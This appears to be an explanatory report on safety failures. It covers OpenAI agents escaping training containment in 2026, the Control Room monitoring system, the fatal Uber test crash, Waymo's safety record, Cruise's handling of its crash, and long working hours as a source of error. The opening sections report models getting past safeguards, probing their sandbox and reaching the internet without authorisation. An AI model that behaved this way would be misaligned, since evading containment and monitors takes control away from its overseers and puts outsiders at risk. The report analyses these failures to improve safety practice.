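A month after the first pause ended, a model in training got past OpenAI's new safeguards and contacted an outside chatbot. A review of older records found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI then paused development for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

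Detection had improved since July. A monitor flagged the model's behaviour, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, whereas in July OpenAI had learned of the break-in with the victim's help. But containment had again failed at a connection that was supposed to be restricted and wasn't. The July review had also missed some older cases.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, with the models cut off from the internet. Cutting them off in July would also have been safer, but OpenAI accepted the loss of realism only after a second failure.

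Control Room, the system behind OpenAI's 35-second stop command, follows the same pattern. Each research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission before producing any output. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request to a model fails until the service is back. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which is sensible given that it found a forgotten copy of the research model on 29 July. Any task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

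### Late 2026

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the weeks of work OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, through hiring and transfers, and that growth picked up significantly after the July incident. These are OpenAI's own records, and the percentage doesn't show how large the effort was to begin with.

Those people also had more to watch. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, about double the September figure. Part of the rise may be a rebound from the September pause. But if monitors miss a constant share of bad behaviour, doubling agent activity doubles the misses, so safety work has to improve about as fast as use grows to keep the number of misses from rising.

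On 24 November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. Anthropic had tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Both companies were still releasing models, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week earlier.

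The staff were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models or to keep future ones inside the laboratories. Keeping them inside would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because a model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the damage there.

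## Self-driving cars: Uber's fatal test crash and Waymo's slower path

Years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers of self-driving cars were putting outsiders at risk by testing their software on public streets, among people who never agreed to take part.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, took 20 months to finish its inquiry. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's own records of the crash, timed to fractions of a second.

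### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It was almost ten at night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The car was traveling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact.

Uber's software first classified an object and then used the classification to predict where it would go.

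| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
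| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors detected her all the way across the road, but each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. That left it with a single position, which isn't enough to determine which way someone is walking.

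With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Nothing alerted the operator at the start of it. When the delay ended, the software could not prevent the crash within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

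Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That is a real danger, but here the delay used up distance the car needed for braking. By a rough calculation, the car was about 74 feet from her when the software registered the emergency. At 43 mph, the full braking force that police measured on that road could have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so without the delay the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

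The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes weren't able to prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had a commercial interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed considerably.

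That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. The board therefore named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

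The operator's inattention was predictable. Uber's safety plan depended on her monitoring the car, but decades of research had shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. They get worse at it as the machine improves, an effect researchers call automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

### How Uber removed its own safeguards

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that this helped Uber double the miles it could log with the same number of people. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

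A second person would have helped even if they were no more diligent than the first. If each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The benefit would probably be larger, because people are less likely to watch television at work beside a colleague whose safety depends on them.

Uber could have caught operators using their phones, because every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors who did check caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Since it seldom checked, it had good reason to think that others were breaking them too, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

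The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, with no background in the field. Uber's policy was to test operators for drugs, but it did so only sporadically and did not test this operator even after the crash. The NTSB attributed the company's failures in assessing risk and supervising operators to an "inadequate safety culture".

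Uber had a sensible engineering reason for each of its decisions, but the combination was dangerous. Volvo's automatic braking, immediate braking by Uber's software or a second operator might each have saved Herzberg, but by March 2018 Uber had removed all three and relied on a single operator. A safety manager might have noticed the combined risk, but nobody at Uber had safety as their main job.

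### The warnings

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an email to Eric Meyhofer, who led the self-driving unit, and to six other executives and lawyers. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that Uber had not properly trained the operators. The Information published the email in December 2018 in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

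Miller wrote that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February and had hit something every 15,000 miles, according to Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018). Operators had to take over every one to three miles, and Uber had been slow to investigate several accidents, including one in which a car drove on the pavement (Smart Cities Dive). He asked for a second operator in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018) and for "a culture rooted in safety" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

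Uber's records show far fewer accidents than Miller's email described. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, or about two a month. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. Miller may have been counting minor damage, or damage while people were driving, which would explain much of the gap. The Information checked his claims with current and former employees. Even if he exaggerated the number of accidents, he was right about the second operator.

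Some employees had objected before him, when Uber removed the second operator, according to Morris (2018) in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*. Morris also writes that Uber cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016. Uber first blamed a human driver, but reporters later found that the software was responsible.

Uber aimed to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018, and Autofile (2018), citing The New York Times, described mounting pressure to meet that goal and impress executives. Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions, while cars from Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, averaged about 5,600 miles in California (12News). The companies drove on different roads and counted interventions differently, so the ratio does not measure relative safety. But differences in counting are unlikely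 to explain a gap of more than 400 times.

Like the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring, Miller pointed out a missing safeguard in writing, and Uber restored it only after someone outside the company was harmed. Uber had just five days to act on his email before the crash, but it needed no new technology to put a second person back in each car. It could also have parked the cars until it had enough operators.

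### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, in December 2018. It drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars and settled which system's braking commands took priority. Uber also removed the one-second delay and changed its software to account for jaywalkers and stop discarding an object's earlier positions.

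According to Uber's simulation, the new software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Engineers can usually prevent a known crash in simulation, so this is weak evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Uber also made more general organisational changes, creating a safety department independent of the development team and letting any employee ask for a halt to testing. It expected a full safety management system to take four to five years, longer than its self-driving unit had existed before the crash.

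Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reported that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, used that phrase several times in a meeting with staff. Insiders told Business Insider that the new rules had not fixed the unit's internal problems, although employees in a leaked survey felt good about the safety of the cars. Uber later gave up developing its own self-driving cars, as Automotive World reported, and sold the unit.

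The NTSB also criticised the regulators. The federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), only invited developers to report on their own safety. By late 2019, 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Uber sent its report in November 2018, after the crash. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and to evaluate them. In 2021, NHTSA instead ordered developers to report their crashes, which was more useful to outsiders comparing companies.

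### Waymo's method

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, about seven years before Uber's testing got going, the reporter Daisuke Wakabayashi told Cheddar. Google encountered automation complacency early. In October 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that employees trying out a motorway version of the system around 2013 had napped, put on make-up and used their phones at up to 56 mph. The company dropped features that relied on a person to take over in an emergency and aimed for a car that needed no driver. Krafcik described this in the same autumn that Uber removed the second operator from its test cars.

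Waymo still used operators for testing, over many years and millions of miles. It generally starts in a new city with people at the wheel, then carries its own employees with nobody in the driver's seat, and then opens to the public. It reached its first million driverless miles in early 2023, about 14 years after the project began. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over those miles that met the standard for a police report.

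On the kinds of streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have about 0.23 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill somebody. A driverless car as dangerous as the average human driver would therefore usually complete a million miles without such a crash, so that distance provides very little evidence about the risk of serious crashes. Waymo could not have relied on driverless miles alone to show that its cars were safe enough to operate without a driver.

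Waymo relied on other evidence. Its engineers reconstructed real fatal crashes to see how their software would have responded, and they ran staged tests of collision avoidance. In 2023 Waymo also published a paper on how to build a credible safety case, which *Waymo Safety Methodology* lists with the company's earlier safety reports. A safety case is the kind of argument that OpenAI began asking for before training runs in 2026. Waymo wrote and judged its own safety case, so publication matters mainly because it let critics read the reasoning.

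After that, Waymo grew quickly. Its driverless total passed 22 million miles by June 2024, 127 million by September 2025 and 220 million by March 2026, and it now grows by over four million miles a week. Waymo was slow mainly in the years before it removed the operator.

### Waymo's record

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported Waymo's latest results in June, covering 220.6 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table uses Waymo's figures, some rounded, to compare its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

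| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 50 | about 3 | 94% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 370 | 66 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 860 | about 156 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| An injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 139 | 73 | 48% |

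Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. This is probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

An earlier version of the comparison, covering 56 million miles, was peer-reviewed. It found 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes. The advantage has held while the mileage roughly tripled and the company entered new cities, which is good evidence that Waymo did not expand faster than its software could handle.

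The figures are limited in part because Waymo does the analysis itself, although it uses reports required by NHTSA and publishes the list so that others can repeat the count. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where it drives, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

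The benchmark for injuries also relies on an estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo has had only three serious crashes, so the true reduction in those could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused two or three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a useful comparison.

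The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own count and reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimated that only 22% of 736 reported self-driving car crashes were serious enough that a human driver would have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million.

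Waymo has also made mistakes. It issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. In early 2026 a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph, and the child reported minor injuries (The Verge Today (2026)). The safety board that investigated Uber opened an inquiry.

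These cases show the benefit and the risk of updating a fleet of cars like a website. Waymo can correct every car with one software update, but until it does, every car has the same fault. If that fault makes the cars illegally pass school buses, it happens wherever they drive, not just in one town as it would with a bad human driver.

### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was expanding in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. On 10 August 2023 California's regulators allowed both companies to run paid driverless rides there at all hours, but Cruise lost its permission within 11 weeks.

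On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more damage than the crash itself. On 24 October California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened and published the findings in January 2024. The lawyers found that staff knew about the dragging before they met officials but did not mention it. Staff had planned to let officials see it in a video of the crash, but poor internet connections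 interfered with the video. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024.

The Cruise crash is weaker evidence against the company's engineering than the Tempe crash is against Uber's, because a human driver started it and few engineers would have anticipated the sequence of events. Cruise's response is stronger evidence about its culture. A fast-moving company depends on learning from its failures, but Cruise's staff were preoccupied with correcting the public impression that their car had caused the accident.

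### How far the comparison holds

Uber, Cruise and Waymo differed in resources as well as caution. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for Waymo's years of testing without revenue. Uber was losing money, and Morris reported that many observers thought its future depended on self-driving cars. Waymo could be patient partly because it was rich and had started early, so other companies could not have copied its method just by choosing to.

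Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles before the Tempe crash. At the average American death rate, that distance has a 3% or 4% chance of including a death, so bad luck alone is a possible but unlikely explanation. The outcomes of three companies are too few to rule luck in or out. The investigators' findings are better evidence, because they show which safeguards Uber removed and how each might have saved Herzberg.

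Waymo is a good example for supporters of releasing early. It learned from real streets, made mistakes there and fixed them, and probably prevented hundreds of injuries. If it had waited for proof that its cars never crash, human drivers would have caused those injuries. But Waymo removed the human driver only after years of supervised driving, and it expanded the service as evidence came in, much as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages.

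This method suits roads unusually well. A car crash can hurt only the people nearby, and police reports record the serious ones. Human drivers provide a standard to beat, and the next million miles in a city will be much like the last. By contrast, an AI model can fail without anyone noticing or in thousands of places at once, and a new model may behave in ways that its predecessor's record doesn't predict. OpenAI's agents also looked for a way around their sandbox, whereas Uber's software wasn't trying to get around its brakes.

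Automation complacency carries over to AI more directly. Developers often rely on a person to approve an agent's actions or to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. If the agent is right 999 times in 1,000, the person will probably stop reading carefully, just as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. A company that counts human approval as a safeguard should test it, for example by inserting harmful requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

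AI companies also publish too little for anyone to calculate an incident rate like Waymo's crash rate. IIHS could calculate Waymo's rate because the company published its miles. It couldn't do this for Cruise, whose 50 comparable crashes might have been many or few for the distance driven. The count of incidents at OpenAI in 2026 can't be converted to a rate either.

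## Long hours and launch sprints as a source of error

Tiredness can keep people from catching a machine's mistakes, as distraction did when Uber's operator was watching television. Many people at AI companies work very long hours, especially before a launch or deadline. Research on other kinds of work suggests that tired and hurried people make more mistakes. It is much harder to establish whether this has contributed to any failure at an AI company.

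### How long people work

The best-described crunch at an AI company is the seven-week sprint that produced OpenAI's Codex in spring 2025. French-Owen writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he returned early from paternity leave to take part. He was up until 11 or midnight most nights, and until four the night before the launch. He woke at 5:30 with his newborn, went back to the office at seven, and worked most weekends. If he worked from seven until 11 without a break, his weekdays alone came to 80 hours. He can't have slept much more than six hours most nights, partly because of the baby.

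The team of about 17 built a system for running code in containers (isolated environments), trained a custom model to edit code, and gave the agent internet access. A mistake in these parts of an agent can let it do things it shouldn't.

Other leaders have made long hours a policy. In November 2022, weeks after buying Twitter, Elon Musk emailed the staff that the company would have to be "extremely hardcore" and gave them until the next day to commit to long hours at high intensity or leave with three months' pay. His AI company, xAI, seems to have worked in a similar way. Its finance chief, Mike Liberatore, left in July 2025 and wrote on LinkedIn that in his 102 days there he had been in the office seven days a week and worked more than 120 hours a week, which would leave less than seven hours a day for sleep and everything else.

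In February 2025 The New York Times reported a memo from Google co-founder Sergey Brin to staff working on the Gemini models. He called 60 hours a week the sweet spot of productivity and complained about people who did the bare minimum, but warned that those who worked much longer could burn out. That summer Wired reported that some American AI startups had adopted "996", a Chinese schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours in total. China's highest court declared the schedule illegal in 2021.

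At the end of June 2025, about six weeks after the Codex launch, Wired reported that OpenAI would largely shut down for a week so that employees could recover. Many had been working about 80 hours a week. One of the company's leaders warned employees that Meta would use the break to try to recruit them.

The best-known accounts from 2026 are about pace more than hours. David Robinson described OpenAI as frantic, and OpenAI's responders spent the Independence Day weekend dealing with the service that its agents had taken over. None of the figures above comes from timesheets, and people who work long weeks tend to overstate their hours.

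### What tiredness does to people's work

Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *Need for Sleep*, tested how one night without sleep affects programmers. They gave 45 final-year computer science students in Italy 90 minutes to write a program that turns English into Pig Latin, a word game. Twenty-three had agreed to stay up the night before, and 22 had slept normally. The researchers then ran 13 automatic checks on the programs, which the students had not seen.

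Eight of the 23 students in the sleepless group did better on at least one measure of a reaction test than they had when rested, so the researchers doubted that they had stayed awake and excluded them. The remaining sleepless students passed an average of 14.4% of the checks (about two), while the rested students passed 28.6% (nearly four). The result hardly changed with the eight included. The sleepless students also took fewer programming steps and followed the required method less often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

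The students chose their own groups because the university could not order anyone to stay awake. Those who volunteered to stay awake may have differed in other ways, although the two groups had similar grades. The students also averaged half a year of professional experience, which makes them poor stand-ins for senior engineers, who know their systems well and can do much of the work by habit.

The short nights of a seven-week sprint also differ from a night without sleep. Fucci and colleagues describe a study of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products, whose reactions slowed by up to 4% after a night of less than six hours of sleep. After two such nights in a row, they could take up to six days to recover fully. The slowdown itself is harmless, but the recovery time suggests that one free weekend may not be enough after a hard week.

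Hospitals provide better evidence about serious mistakes by trained people. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, ran a randomised trial in two units of a Boston hospital. In one unit, interns, doctors in their first year of training, followed the traditional schedule of 77 to 81 hours a week, with shifts of up to 34 hours. In the other, their schedule limited them to 63 hours a week and about 16 hours in a row, though interns on both schedules often worked longer than planned. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record mistakes, and two other physicians rated each mistake without knowing which schedule the intern was on.

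On the traditional schedule, interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day), 35.9% more than the 100.1 on the shorter schedule. They also made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors. This is the most worrying result for AI companies, because diagnosis resembles the work of an engineer who has to decide what a strange alert means. But the result is fragile, because it rests on about 24 errors on the traditional schedule and three on the shorter one.

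The trial found no significant difference in the rate of preventable injuries between the schedules, but it had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the injuries that interns caused. Colleagues may also have limited the harm from long shifts, since units on the traditional schedule intercepted 37.2% more serious errors before they reached a patient. The trial changed only the interns' hours, whereas in a crunch the colleagues who might catch a mistake are usually tired too.

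Later research is less clear. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review of studies of trainee doctors, found too little evidence to conclude that limiting their hours makes medicine safer. One American study it cites found that restrictions did not significantly change how long paediatric trainees worked or slept, so the study could hardly show whether rest helps.

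Doctors may also cope with lost sleep better than most people. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 studies in which sleep loss reduced performance less among trainee doctors than among people outside medicine. The hospital figures may therefore understate the effect on engineers. But unlike interns in intensive care, engineers can usually put off a difficult decision until morning.

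### Whether long weeks produce more

Long hours might still be worth some extra mistakes if people got much more done. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed First World War records of British munitions workers, most of them women, using 122 weekly observations of four groups doing different jobs. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week, then rose more slowly and peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as those who worked 56.

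For the same number of weekly hours, workers produced about 10% less if they had no day off. Pencavel estimated that someone who worked eight hours a day for six days produced slightly more than someone who worked ten hours a day for seven.

Brin's 60 hours is close to Pencavel's peak, and a 996 week is well past it. The match is probably a coincidence, because making shell parts for piece rates has little in common with designing experiments, where a researcher may get more from one good idea than from a month of routine work. Pencavel's records also leave out people who were off sick, so they may understate the effects of exhaustion.

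The general shape of the curve of output against hours worked matters more for safety than exactly where it peaks. Near the peak, another hour adds almost nothing to output, but a tired person can still make a mistake during that hour. The best working week for a team that needs to avoid serious mistakes is therefore shorter than the week that maximises its output, wherever the peak is for programmers.

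### What hurry does to software

Research on deadlines addresses a different part of crunch from research on sleep, because a person can be short of time and still sleep eight hours a night. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers on deadlines and schedules.

Among the papers that statistically tested the effects of time pressure, using company data or experiments, nine found lower quality under pressure and three found the opposite. In two of those three, the difference was so small that chance could easily explain it, but the same is true of at least one of the nine. Moderate pressure usually made people more efficient, but in two papers that benefit reversed when the pressure grew too great.

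Kuutila and colleagues suspect that time pressure lowers quality mainly because people spend less time on the work. A team in a crunch tries to avoid this by working more hours, so studies of time pressure may exaggerate how much a deadline harms its work. But tired people may use the extra hours badly, and few studies examine both effects together.

The review also describes what people leave out when they are short of time. In one interview study, developers under pressure worked harder but began to skip code reviews, tests and documentation. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. An analysis at a telecoms company attributed 40% of all defects and 70% of faults in algorithms to time pressure. Those figures may be too high, because deadlines are easy to blame. But algorithms make up much of the code that trains a model, and a fault in them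 may produce no error message.

None of these studies tested frontier researchers, and it is unclear how much experience protects people. In an accounting study, professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse. But in a software maintenance experiment, time pressure helped less knowledgeable participants by 16% and more knowledgeable ones by 6%.

### How crunch could lead to a safety failure

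Crunch could lead to a serious failure in several ways. Some of the steps in these paths have happened at AI companies, but in every case the link to long hours is still an inference.

| Possible route | Documented at an AI company | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tired people make slips | Anthropic and OpenAI each traced a serious training fault to a wrong setting | That the people who chose the settings were tired |
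| Too few people review the work | Anthropic made training environments faster than it could vet them | That reviewers missed faults because of long hours |
| Staff dismiss an alert | OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alert on 27 June 2026 | That rested staff would have stopped it |
| Managers shorten the tests | OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into a week | That the testers were too tired to notice problems |
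| Disagreeing becomes costly | OpenAI executives told two worried employees that tests had to go ahead quickly | That exhaustion made staff less willing to object |

Most of the documented cases involve rushing or understaffing, which can happen without anyone working late. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, but this mainly shows that agents run on weekends. Someone has to be on call for them, and a company can do this by hiring more people or asking existing staff to work longer.

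The routes can also combine. Suppose a team makes 200 changes before a launch and 2% of them are faulty. Review catches 70% of the faults and tests catch half of the rest, so on average 0.6 faults reach users. Now suppose tiredness raises the share of faulty changes to 2.7%, about the same proportional increase as in the hospital trial, while review catches only 50% of the faults and tests only 40% of the rest. An average of 1.6 faults now reach users, nearly three times as many, although review and tests both still catch a large share of the faults.

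The review includes a start-up that researchers observed for 19 months, while it grew from four students to a $125 million business and then went bankrupt. Quick decisions helped it grow at first. Its managers then created an artificial sense of emergency to keep decisions fast, and eventually they ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important to them than deciding correctly. This is a single company, but the researchers saw the change happen rather than relying on former employees' memories.

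No published study appears to link working hours at AI companies to safety incidents. Such a study would need records of both, and the companies don't publish working hours. The hospital trial gives a reason to expect some effect, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a company where programs test much of the work and a faulty launch can often be reversed.

### The defence of the sprint

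French-Owen says he had not worked so hard in nearly a decade, but he also calls the Codex launch one of the highlights of his career. In the 53 days after the launch, Codex produced 630,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). He credits a senior team that needed little direction and thinks the project would have failed without them.

Kuutila and colleagues describe a survey in which software teams made better decisions when they found time pressure stimulating. In separate experiments, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and less likely to continue a failing project. A short sprint might therefore make an experienced team more candid, so deadlines may not always silence objections.

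Codex was also a reasonable product to hurry. The team turned it on with software switches, so OpenAI could have turned it off if it had failed badly. A tired engineer who exposes a model's weights to thieves could not undo the mistake that way. The launch is also weak evidence about hidden faults, because French-Owen wrote less than two months after it and some faults take longer to appear.

His example is weakest as a defense of permanent long hours. He joined the sprint by choice, while Musk's staff had a day to choose between long hours and losing their jobs. The sprint also ended after seven weeks. He writes that colleagues on some other OpenAI teams were sprinting "flat-out all the time", though others kept a steadier pace. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, returned to the munitions records to examine how a long week affects the next one,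 hypothesizing that people who don't recover do worse afterwards.

Promises of rest after a deadline are easy to break. At another company in the software review, employees competed to spend the most time at work. They expected time off after each deadline but mostly didn't get it, and 80-hour weeks became more common. Long hours also affect who stays. A study of a company in Malta found that mothers had the most trouble meeting its demands. When people leave because of such demands, the company also loses the objections they would have raised.

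Companies can plan for rest without giving up launch dates. One large software company scheduled buffer periods in which developers stopped writing code and had no set tasks. Its teams used this time to reconsider their plans and deal with unexpected problems, and they met their release dates more reliably.

Shorter hours can mean more handovers, and information can be lost at each one. To reduce this risk, the Boston hospital used a written handover form and had its evening and night interns overlap for an hour. It also needed four interns to do the work of three. A frontier AI company could probably afford the extra reviewers and on-call staff, since OpenAI quickly found extra engineers for the Codex launch.
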